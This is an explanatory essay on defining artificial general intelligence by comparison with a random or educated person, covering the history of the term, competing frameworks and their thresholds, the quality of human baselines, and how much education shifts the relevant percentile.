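# Defining AGI by Comparison with a Random Educated Person, and Why the Choice of Threshold Matters

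## What does it mean to define AGI by comparison with a person?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the wide range of intellectual work people do, rather than a single job such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about how capable such a system has to be. Most say it must do as well as a person at thinking tasks, but they differ on whether that person is an ordinary adult, an educated one, a practised worker or the best expert alive. The reference person is the human, real or statistical, whose performance an AI must match under a given definition. Together, the reference person and a set of tasks determine the threshold, the level of performance at which a system counts as AGI.

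Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. After OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might be AGI or close to it, the journalist Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had reached the milestone years earlier by some older definitions but still lacked essential faculties by others.

### How a human became the measure

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland described "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do almost any industrial or military job that needs a human mind. He thought that human limits, such as tiredness, mistakes and reluctance to fight, had held back arms races, so the important change would come when machines could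 take over from people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. A system only had to do such work well enough to replace a person, and did not need to be conscious or work like a brain.

Computer scientists arrived at the same phrase independently. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI whose working title, "Real AI", he considered too controversial. Goertzel says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The name was also something of a protest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,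 Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled that some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, as with the chess machine Deep Blue, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

The definition in Goertzel's book made no comparison with a person. It described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve new ones. Legg went further and tried to define intelligence without referring to humans. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, he proposed scoring an agent on how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment's result gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count most. But nobody can calculate K in general, and its value depends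 on the choice of programming language, which has no single correct answer.

A definition of AGI needs a reference point, and Legg came to think it should be human intelligence. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he argued that human intelligence certainly exists, that we know roughly what it is, that it has changed the world, and that a machine that matched it could do the thinking work in the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from the Center for AI Safety, uses the human comparison because humans are the only example of general intelligence we have.

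In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Some researchers reject any definition of AGI based on human ability. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition built around one species cannot be called general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" picks out no definite level. This last objection seems right when the term is used alone, but it is much weaker once a definition names a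 population and says where in that population the bar sits, as makers of psychological tests routinely do. The objection about generality still holds, but it applies mainly to the word "general" in the name. Comparing AI with people is useful even if human intelligence is peculiar, because people do the work that AI might take over.

### Four choices inside the comparison

jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay on the history of the term, takes issue with journalists who gloss AGI as AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks. Better than some humans, its author wonders, or all of them? And does negotiating a salary count as cognitive, or falling in love? Anyone who defines AGI by comparison has to settle who the reference person is, which statistic stands for that person's ability, which tasks count (and how many of them the AI must match), and under what conditions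 the two compete.

A random person is drawn from a whole adult population, which the definition has to specify, such as all adults in Norway or all adults in the world. A random educated person is drawn only from adults who have reached a stated level of schooling. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They reason that real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people typically develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling.

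Another DeepMind team, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), took a different approach in *Position*, which sets out a scale of "Levels of AGI". The "Emerging" level requires only that a system equal or slightly beat an unskilled human. Every higher level compares the AI with adults who already have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For English writing, the team would compare an AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

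Loose wording can hide whether a definition compares the machine with a typical person or a typical practitioner. One definition common in surveys of AI experts, "high-level machine intelligence", requires a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". A typical human cannot do dentistry at all, so the sensible reading is a typical dentist. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues interpret the phrase to mean typical practitioners in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but the definition doesn't specify this.

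A definition that compares AGI with a person also has to specify when that person lives. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that better education and technology make people more capable, which raises the standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. The paper avoids this by comparing AGI with the median individual among today's humans.

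Suppose five people take a test and score 40, 55, 60, 70 and 95. The median is the middle score, 60, which is better than half of the other scores. The average is 64, because one very high score pulls it up. An AI that scores 65 beats three of the five people, so it is at the 60th percentile of this group and has a 60 percent chance of beating a member picked at random. Leaving ties aside, a percentile is always the chance of beating a random member of the group. So on any single task, being "as good as a random educated person", in the sense of having an even chance of beating one, amounts to being "as good as the median educated person".

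Percentiles don't show how far apart people's scores are. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread, and in a bell curve about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. On that scale the 90th percentile is about 119 and the 99th about 135. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th takes 19 IQ points, and moving from the 90th to the 99th takes another 16, even though the second step covers far fewer percentiles. Morris and colleagues use these three percentiles for the levels they call Competent, Expert and Exceptional.

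Defining AGI by comparison with a person requires a human baseline, which is the measured score of a described group of people on the same test the AI takes. If 300 adults with a high-school education take a 50-question test and their median score is 31, the baseline is 31, and an AI that scores 40 has beaten it. Comparing the AI with lawyers would require giving the test to a group of lawyers.

How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Pocket calculators, as Musser points out, are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, basing the claim on breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be reliably good at what it attempts.

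Some definitions of AGI count all cognitive tasks, while others count economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does. Morris and colleagues object that the economic version may miss abilities with no clear economic value, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence.

Definitions also differ on whether a system must match people at "all" cognitive tasks or only "most". Nobody can list every cognitive task, so Legg suggested to Patel testing a system very broadly, then inviting people to look for something that humans can typically do and the system cannot. If they try hard and fail, it is AGI. On social media Legg has also used the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks". In *no virginia agi is not imminent*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called that statement a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts. "Most" is vaguer still, and Sarma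 and colleagues note that OpenAI's charter does not specify what "most" means or which tasks count. An alternative is to grade breadth as well as skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who divide generality into five levels by the range of tasks an agent has mastered.

Time, tools and cost can each change the result of comparing a person with an AI system. Burnell and colleagues want both to work from the same instructions with access to the same tools. They also want to measure speed, since a system that fixes a coding bug in a minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Tools complicate the comparison because modern AI systems come with search engines and calculators attached. Crediting the whole package with intelligence is a bit like deciding that someone became cleverer because you handed them a calculator. Burnell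 and colleagues accept that drawback, partly because outsiders often cannot separate a model from the tools around it.

Cost matters because it falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI could therefore match the reference person years before anyone would find it worth paying for.

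### Five definitions side by side

The table lists the reference people from lowest to highest. TED-AI stands for "top-expert-dominating AI", a term the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced for forecasting.

| Reference person | Source | Wording | Statistic | Tasks to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | Legg, to Patel | "can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do" | "Typically", no number | All, as far as a determined search can tell |
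| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | No percentile in the wording | All of ten broad abilities |
| Skilled adult | Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Median | Most cognitive tasks |
| Human workers | OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not stated | Most paid work |
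| Top experts | TED-AI, as Sarma and colleagues word it | "match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks" | The best | Virtually all |

The word "humans" in OpenAI's charter could refer to anyone. The charter's definition ranks near the top because Morris and colleagues judged that it fits their 99th-percentile level better than their median one. Conditions are the least specified part of the five wordings, none of which includes a price or a time limit.

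The rows are also easy to confuse. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, then equate this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, which is the median of skilled adults. The two medians may be close for everyday reading, but they are far apart for writing software, because the median adult cannot program. Both papers come from Google DeepMind, and Legg is an author of both.

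### Jagged profiles

Comparing AI systems with people is complicated because the systems improve unevenly. They don't pass the ordinary person at everything, then the educated person, then the expert. A system can be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. According to jasmi.news, AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". When Hendrycks and colleagues graded OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

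Jaggedness makes the choice between "all" and "most" matter as much as the choice of person. An AI might rank at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 60th and 20th percentiles of educated adults on five tasks. It would pass a test that requires expert-level performance on most tasks, since it is above the 90th percentile on three of the five, but its 20th-percentile task would make it fail a test that requires only median performance on all of them. Its average percentile, about 74, misleadingly suggests a solidly above-average generalist. Under an "all tasks" rule, the result depends only on the system's weakest skill relative to the reference person. This is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things by the time it qualifies.

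Two questions follow. The first is whether a random person, a random educated person and an expert differ enough that the choice among them changes whether, or when, an AI counts as AGI. The second is whether an AI that matches an educated adult at everything will soon match the best experts too.

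## How have researchers turned "as good as a person" into a test?

A test for either question needs a set of tasks, people's scores on those tasks, and a rule for when the AI has done well enough. Morris and colleagues supplied a scale without tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote tasks and pass marks, then graded two OpenAI models. Burnell and colleagues designed a protocol for testing people and AI systems side by side, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed adding a time limit. An AI system can pass one of these tests and fail another, partly because the tests compare it with different people and partly because their rules treat a single serious weakness differently.

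### Percentiles of people who have the skill

Morris and colleagues began by examining the strengths and flaws of nine earlier definitions of AGI. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, often shows only how easily people are fooled. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" requires a machine to have a mind, and scientists do not agree on how to check for one. Marcus once proposed five tasks, among them understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Passing all five might not be enough to make a system an AGI, though failing some might rule it out.

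They then drew up six principles. A definition should describe what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside, and should cover both breadth and skill. It should count thinking tasks but not physical ones, and the thinking tasks should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should require only that a system can do the work, not that anyone has put it to use, since laws or public unease might prevent that. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than an exam. The definition should also set out stages of progress, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

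The resulting scale has six levels of performance, which apply separately to narrow systems, which do one clear job, and to general ones. The examples come from the paper and date from September 2023. The team elsewhere calls the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".

| Level | Bar on a given task | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | A calculator | Paid online workers (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
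| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

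Suppose the task is translating a letter from French into English. The testers would give the letter to, say, 200 adults who know both languages and ask judges to compare their translations with the AI's. If the AI's version beats 130 of the 200, it is at the 65th percentile and rates as Competent at translation. The testers would repeat this for many tasks, and the system's overall rating would be the highest level it reaches on most of them. In 2023 the team thought the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so they rated them Emerging overall.

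The meaning of "Competent" depends on who counts as skilled. In chess, the median player is a casual one if everyone who knows the rules counts, but a far stronger one if only tournament players count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions against common criteria, gives Levels of AGI only partial credit on one criterion because the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification.

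Morris and colleagues also left open how many tasks a system has to pass. They hesitated to set a rule such as 90 percent, but guessed that the right share is very high and short of 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They proposed no benchmark, because choosing the tasks is complicated and they wanted other organisations and disciplines to have a say. They wanted testers to be able to keep adding to any eventual benchmark.

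A system may perform at a lower level in use than in the laboratory. The team rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can, despite its trouble with hands. But many users could not write prompts good enough to get those pictures, so in practice it might have been only Competent.

Putting off these choices leaves open who will eventually make them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that no set procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks, and that the selection of tasks and certification of results remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds its own AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* reports a different complaint from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale has only two settings for generality. It would label as "general" both a chatbot that can barely manage a wide range of tasks and a system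 that can do nearly everything a person can do.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

To get a number, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their reference person and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many kinds of mental test and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember strings of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, but are not especially quick at finding a letter on a page, then short-term memory and speed look like separate abilities. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one are now organized around the theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed it, is a co-author of the paper.

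The team's test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total score of 100 means AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
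| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
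| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old. The 57 means that GPT-5 passed tests worth 57 points, more than half of them in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It does not mean that GPT-5 beat 57 percent of people, or that developers had done 57 percent of the work. The team chose equal weights to reward breadth and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would have scored 51.

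The test awards points in small amounts, many with their own pass mark. A system earns the science points through Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students can take for college credit. A top grade of 5 in one science subject is worth 1 point, and top grades in two or more are worth 2. The test measures pattern-spotting with puzzles in which a person picks the shape that completes a grid. A system below the human average gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets 1 point, and one at the 90th or above gets 2. The system can earn these points once with puzzles in words and again with puzzles in pictures. Some of the pass marks come from psychology laboratories and are odd for a machine. One is based on the "Stroop effect", the delay people show when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and requires the system's delay to be under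 90 milliseconds.

These marks are higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A grade of 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam, and those students have usually studied the subject that year. Few graduates could earn a 5 in chemistry twenty years later. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. So the test compares AI with an unusually capable educated adult, and such a person may not exist.

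The team's target is human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", which could do the work of a whole economy. It therefore didn't want to compare AI with all educated adults combined, because no human knows everything that a cardiologist, a tax lawyer and everybody else know between them. For the same reason, the test limits the points for knowledge, so a model with top grades in physics, chemistry and biology gets the same 2 points as a model with top grades in two of them. This keeps the reference person recognisably human, but it ignores much of what makes current AI unusual, since a model earns no extra points for knowing far more than any one person.

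The zeros for memory storage come from tests that a person with an ordinary memory would find fairly easy. The testers might tell the AI a short story, or introduce it to some invented people and their hobbies. After about 48 hours' worth of other experiences, they would ask it about the story or the people in a new session, with outside tools switched off. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could do this. Companies often work around the problem by giving a model all the relevant text each time, which uses its working memory in place of long-term memory. The team calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

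The framework specifies tasks rather than one fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with whatever good tests exist at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers. It also means two careful graders can reach different totals, and the team expects readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. The tasks are in English and lean towards American culture.

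### Testing people on the same tasks

Burnell and colleagues think existing measures of progress toward AGI miss parts of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. They also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but their list is quite different. Eight are building blocks: perception, producing output such as speech or text, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the "executive functions" that let people plan and hold back impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. Reading, writing and mathematics, which supplied 20 of GPT-5's 57 points, are not separate faculties here, so an AI whose strengths are mainly academic would probably look weaker on this list.

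The team would write several tasks for each faculty and keep them secret, because an AI may only be repeating the answer to a question that appeared in its training data. An independent group would check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, while others should be hard even for the most able people. The formats should also vary, because the quirks of a format such as multiple choice can raise or lower the scores of either people or AI.

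Then the large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks. For each faculty, the testers would combine the results into one score per person and one for the AI, then count how many people the AI beats. This would give ten percentiles, one for each faculty, and no overall score.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles that a system might have:

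- It falls below the sample's median on at least one faculty. It has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations.
- It is above the median on all ten. It can match at least half the sample across the board and is likely to do well in many real situations.
- It reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample at everything.

Even the last profile compares the system only with the people sampled. A thousand ordinary adults may not include a single professional mathematician, so beating 990 of them at problem solving is little evidence of how the system compares with mathematicians. The team advises further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from this profile. They considered the stricter requirement of matching the best score in the sample, but the margin of error on the maximum score is hard to estimate because one exceptional recruit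 could raise the maximum a lot.

They also want a margin of error on every percentile, because a badly worded task can give misleading results, a task meant to test attention may really measure vocabulary, and an AI can give very different answers to the same question. The protocol is still a plan, and the three profiles describe hypothetical systems. The team also found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

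### Adding a time limit

People do better when they have more time, so a human score means little without a time limit. In 2023, Ngo built the time limit into his definition. To count as a "t-AGI", a system has to outperform most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions and recognise objects in photographs. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and do most of the separate tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI would do tasks such as negotiating a deal or reviewing a scientific paper, and a one-month AGI would do tasks such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because almost any longer project breaks down into parts that take a year or less.

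Ngo chose experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming is easy and not very interesting. Levels of AGI uses "skilled adults" for a similar reason, although an expert is presumably better than the median person who has the skill. Ngo chose time as the scale because he expected long tasks to be hardest for AI. Small errors and lapses accumulate, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and yields fewer examples. He also expected that by the time a system can match experts at 100-minute tasks, it should be far better than any human at one-minute tasks.

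Ngo extends the idea to groups by asking whether a system could beat any team of n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion of us working for a year.

t-AGI is hard to use as a test because paying human experts becomes very expensive as t grows. Having 20 experts attempt each of 100 month-long tasks would mean paying for about 167 years of expert work. "Most tasks" and "most experts" are also as vague as "most" is in the other definitions.

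### One uneven system under four rules

Imagine an AI that outperforms 99 percent of people, including specialists, at nine of ten abilities, but does worse than 95 percent of adults at the tenth, remembering things from one day to the next.

Under Levels of AGI, the system's rating depends on the share of tasks it must pass, which nobody has fixed. If the tasks are spread evenly over the ten abilities, it passes 90 percent of them at the 99th-percentile level. A pass mark of 90 percent would make it a Virtuoso AGI, one step short of superintelligence. A pass mark of 95 percent would put it below Competent, because its memory is also worse than the median skilled adult's. Morris and colleagues also use Legg's test, which looks for something that people can typically do and the system cannot. Remembering yesterday's conversation surely qualifies.

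A system with full marks on everything except memory would score 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, or slightly more if it earned a few points for memory, but it would not be an AGI. They use this case to warn that their total can mislead, because a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Burnell and colleagues would give the system the first of their profiles, the one with a significant weakness. But their memory faculty combines knowledge of the world with memory for events, which Hendrycks and colleagues score separately. If the testers simply averaged the memory tasks, the system's encyclopaedic knowledge of facts could raise its memory score above the median and hide the amnesia.

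Under t-AGI, the answer changes with the length of the task. Few one-hour tasks depend on what happened yesterday, so the system could easily be a one-hour AGI. Running a project for a month constantly depends on what happened on earlier days, so the system would probably fail to be a one-month AGI. This is the most informative of the four results because it shows which work the system could and could not do with this weakness.

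Whether one bad ability should disqualify a system depends on whether other abilities can make up for it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst part. Morris and colleagues think broad but imperfect ability would already matter a great deal. Both views can be true, since a system with no lasting memory could change how millions of people work and still be unable to hold most of their jobs.

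A system's result can also depend on whether it is tested with its tools. Suppose the developers give the system a notebook that it can write in and read back the next day. Burnell and colleagues, who test a system together with its tools, would include the notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues would take external tools away in their memory tests. The notebook could therefore turn a failure into a pass under the first protocol but not the second. Testing an AI with its tools seems right for predicting what it will do in the world, since people will use it that way.

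### How good are the human scores?

Any of these tests is only as good as its human scores, which are often poor or missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of how well AI systems answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, only one stated how long the people had and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Someone who glances at a blurry chart for five seconds is a very different point of comparison from someone who studies a sharp one for ten minutes, and readers of most of these reports could not tell which of them the AI had beaten.

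Testers often use human scores from an earlier study instead of collecting their own. *CogArena* (2026), which runs AI agents through classic psychology experiments, is unusually open about this. Of its 31 numerical human baselines, 24 come from the original participants' data, three come from statistics that a paper reported, and four are targets the team set itself. None come from people doing the team's own versions of the tasks. In the visual recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the original study's photographs. People would probably score higher on them than the old human baseline, so the comparison makes the AI look better than it should. The team plans to test people on all ten new tasks.

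The other frameworks also use published human scores as thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require 87.5 percent on one published test of reasoning about other people's beliefs and 85.4 percent on another. These scores are less precise than their decimals suggest unless we know who took the tests and how hard they tried. Bored or unpaid participants tend to score below their real ability, which lowers the threshold, while participants who secretly use a chatbot raise it.

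Small samples also make percentiles imprecise. If an AI beats 6 people out of 10, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80. If it beats 600 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 57 to 63. High thresholds are even harder to estimate because they depend on the few people at the top. With 50 participants, the 99th percentile depends on the single best scorer.

Better reporting would fix part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report their chemical and biological tests, asks them to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications those people had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and to give another point of comparison.

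*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) has a well-documented human baseline. The researchers recruited 300 senior medical students with formal training in psychiatry in Shandong, China, and paid them modestly. Under supervision and without knowing the AI's results, the students answered questions from the same 1,737-question test that the AI took, with six students answering each question. The baseline is the average share of students who got a question right.

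Even this design cannot supply the percentiles that the AGI definitions need. Each student answers about 35 questions, and on 35 questions a student who would get 60 percent of the whole test right could easily score 52 or 68. The average over all 300 students is reliable, but the ranking of individual students is mostly noise, so the results could not show with any confidence that the AI had reached the 90th percentile. To find percentiles, each person has to answer many questions on each ability. If 1,000 adults each spent an hour on each of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, at 20 dollars an hour, their pay would total 200,000 dollars, a trivial sum for an AI company. AI companies could therefore easily get good baselines for ordinary educated adults. Good baselines for experts will remain much harder to get, because experts are scarcer, cost more per hour and do work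 that takes longer to test.

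## How far apart are a random person and a random educated person?

A random educated person can be almost level with a random person or far ahead, depending on which country's adults testers recruit for the baseline and how much schooling they count as educated.

### Which adults, and how much schooling?

The median adult in the United States has some college education but no degree. According to census figures in *DataPoints* (Phillippe, 2025), 8.5 percent of people aged 25 or over in 2024 had no high-school diploma, 27.9 percent had only a diploma, 14 percent had some college but no degree, 10.9 percent had a two-year associate degree, 23.7 percent had a bachelor's degree, and 14.9 percent had a master's or higher. The first three groups add up to 50.4 percent, so the median falls just inside the "some college" group.

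About 92 percent of American adults count as "educated" if a high-school diploma is enough, 39 percent if it takes a bachelor's degree, and 15 percent if it takes a master's. Burnell and colleagues set their threshold at upper secondary education, which excludes only about one US adult in twelve. The share also depends on the age range. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025) reports that 42.8 percent of people aged 25 to 39 have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 34.2 percent of those aged 55 or over.

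According to the OECD's *To what level have adults studied?*, on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 19 percent of adults aged 25 to 64 lack an upper secondary qualification, 40 percent have one but nothing higher, and 41 percent have some tertiary education (college or university). Only 3 percent of the tertiary-educated hold a doctorate, or about 1.2 percent of all adults.

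*Population aged 25 to 64, by highest attained level of education*, a table from the German research ministry (BMFTR), shows that in 2023 about 30 percent of Indian adults had less than a primary education and only a quarter had completed upper secondary school. In the United States, 92 percent of adults meet that second threshold.

The typical adult worldwide probably finished lower secondary school and stopped there or soon after. *Dimensions of global population projections*, a set of forecasts from around 2010, projected that about 65 percent of women and 72 percent of men over 15 would have reached at least that level by 2020. *A dataset of human capital-weighted population estimates for 185 countries* (Marois, Crespo Cuaresma et al., 2024) uses averages of 9.3 years of schooling for the world in 2015 and 13.2 years for Americans aged 25 to 54 in 2020, so a random American is already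 educated by world standards.

A year of schooling also teaches more in some places than in others. Six in ten adolescents worldwide fall short of basic proficiency in mathematics and reading, according to an analysis that *Measuring human capital using global learning data* cites. In Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, three-quarters of third-grade pupils could not read a simple sentence like "the name of the dog is Puppy". Marois and colleagues correct for such differences using adult literacy test scores. Their correction for the United States in 2020 is 1.33 times the 2015 world average.

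The best direct evidence on adults comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions in 2023. The questions are practical. *How representative are student convenience samples?* describes a sample task in which people read a list of preschool rules and work out the latest time a child should arrive. Scores run from 0 to 500, and the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports an average literacy score of 260, with a standard deviation of 55. Finland averaged 296, the United States 258 and Chile 218.

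A person's country can matter more than their schooling. Finns who stopped at upper secondary school averaged 288, higher than the average for tertiary-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries and regions. Tertiary-educated Chileans averaged 249, below the average for all American adults. Finland's overall average is 78 points above Chile's. That is about the same as the 76-point gap between tertiary-educated adults and those without upper secondary education in the average country, a figure from the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*.

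Two people with the same level of education can also differ a lot in skill if they went to school in different countries. *Skill deficits among foreign-educated immigrants* compares people who took the survey in the United States. Immigrants educated abroad scored 0.82 SD lower in literacy and 0.54 SD lower in numeracy than native-born Americans of the same age and level of education. After an adjustment for how well the immigrants said they read English, the gaps shrank to 0.41 SD in literacy and 0.18 SD in numeracy, so about half of the literacy gap seems to come from language. Immigrants are not a random sample of the countries they left, so these figures do not measure those countries' schools very well. But they suggest that a definition of AGI that says "college-educated adult" without naming a country does not set the required skill level very precisely.

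### From schooling to a percentile

For a given population and level of schooling, the size of the gap depends on how strongly schooling correlates with the ability being tested. A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's schooling doesn't help predict their ability, and a correlation of 1 means that schooling predicts ability exactly, with more schooling always going with higher ability.

Suppose that 30 percent of adults count as educated, that the correlation is 0.5, and that both schooling and ability follow bell curves. The calculation then takes three steps:

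1. Line everyone up by schooling. The top 30 percent are, on average, 1.16 SD above the population's average schooling.
2. With a correlation of 0.5, a person who is one SD above average in schooling is on average half an SD above average in ability. So the average educated person is 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 SD above average in ability.
3. On a bell curve, 0.58 SD above average is about the 72nd percentile. On an IQ-style scale it would be a score of 109.

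In general, the educated person's advantage in SDs is r × φ(z) / p. Here r is the correlation, p is the share of people who count as educated, z is the cut-off on the schooling curve that leaves a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. With p = 0.3, z is 0.52 and φ(z) is 0.348, so φ(z) / p is 1.16, the figure used in the first step.

In this example, the average educated person is at the 72nd percentile, but a random educated person would outscore a random member of the whole population only about two times in three. Educated people's abilities vary almost as much as the whole population's, with an SD about 0.9 times as large. If the correlation were 0.8, the average educated person would be 0.93 SD above the population average, near the 82nd percentile, and a random educated person would score higher a little over three times in four.

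The table applies the same formula to the real shares given above. Each percentile is relative to adults in that row's country and is calculated with the formula, not measured by tests.

| Who counts as educated | Share of adults | Average educated person, correlation 0.5 | Average educated person, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma or more, US | 91.5% | 53rd percentile | 55th percentile |
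| Bachelor's degree or more, US | 38.6% | 69th | 79th |
| The worked example | 30% | 72nd | 82nd |
| Upper secondary or more, India | 25% | 74th | 85th |
| Master's degree or more, US | 14.9% | 78th | 89th |
| Doctorate, average OECD country | 1.2% | 90th | 98th |

If "educated" means having a high-school diploma, a random educated American is barely distinguishable from a random American, because almost everyone qualifies. A random educated American is unusual only if the term requires a university degree.

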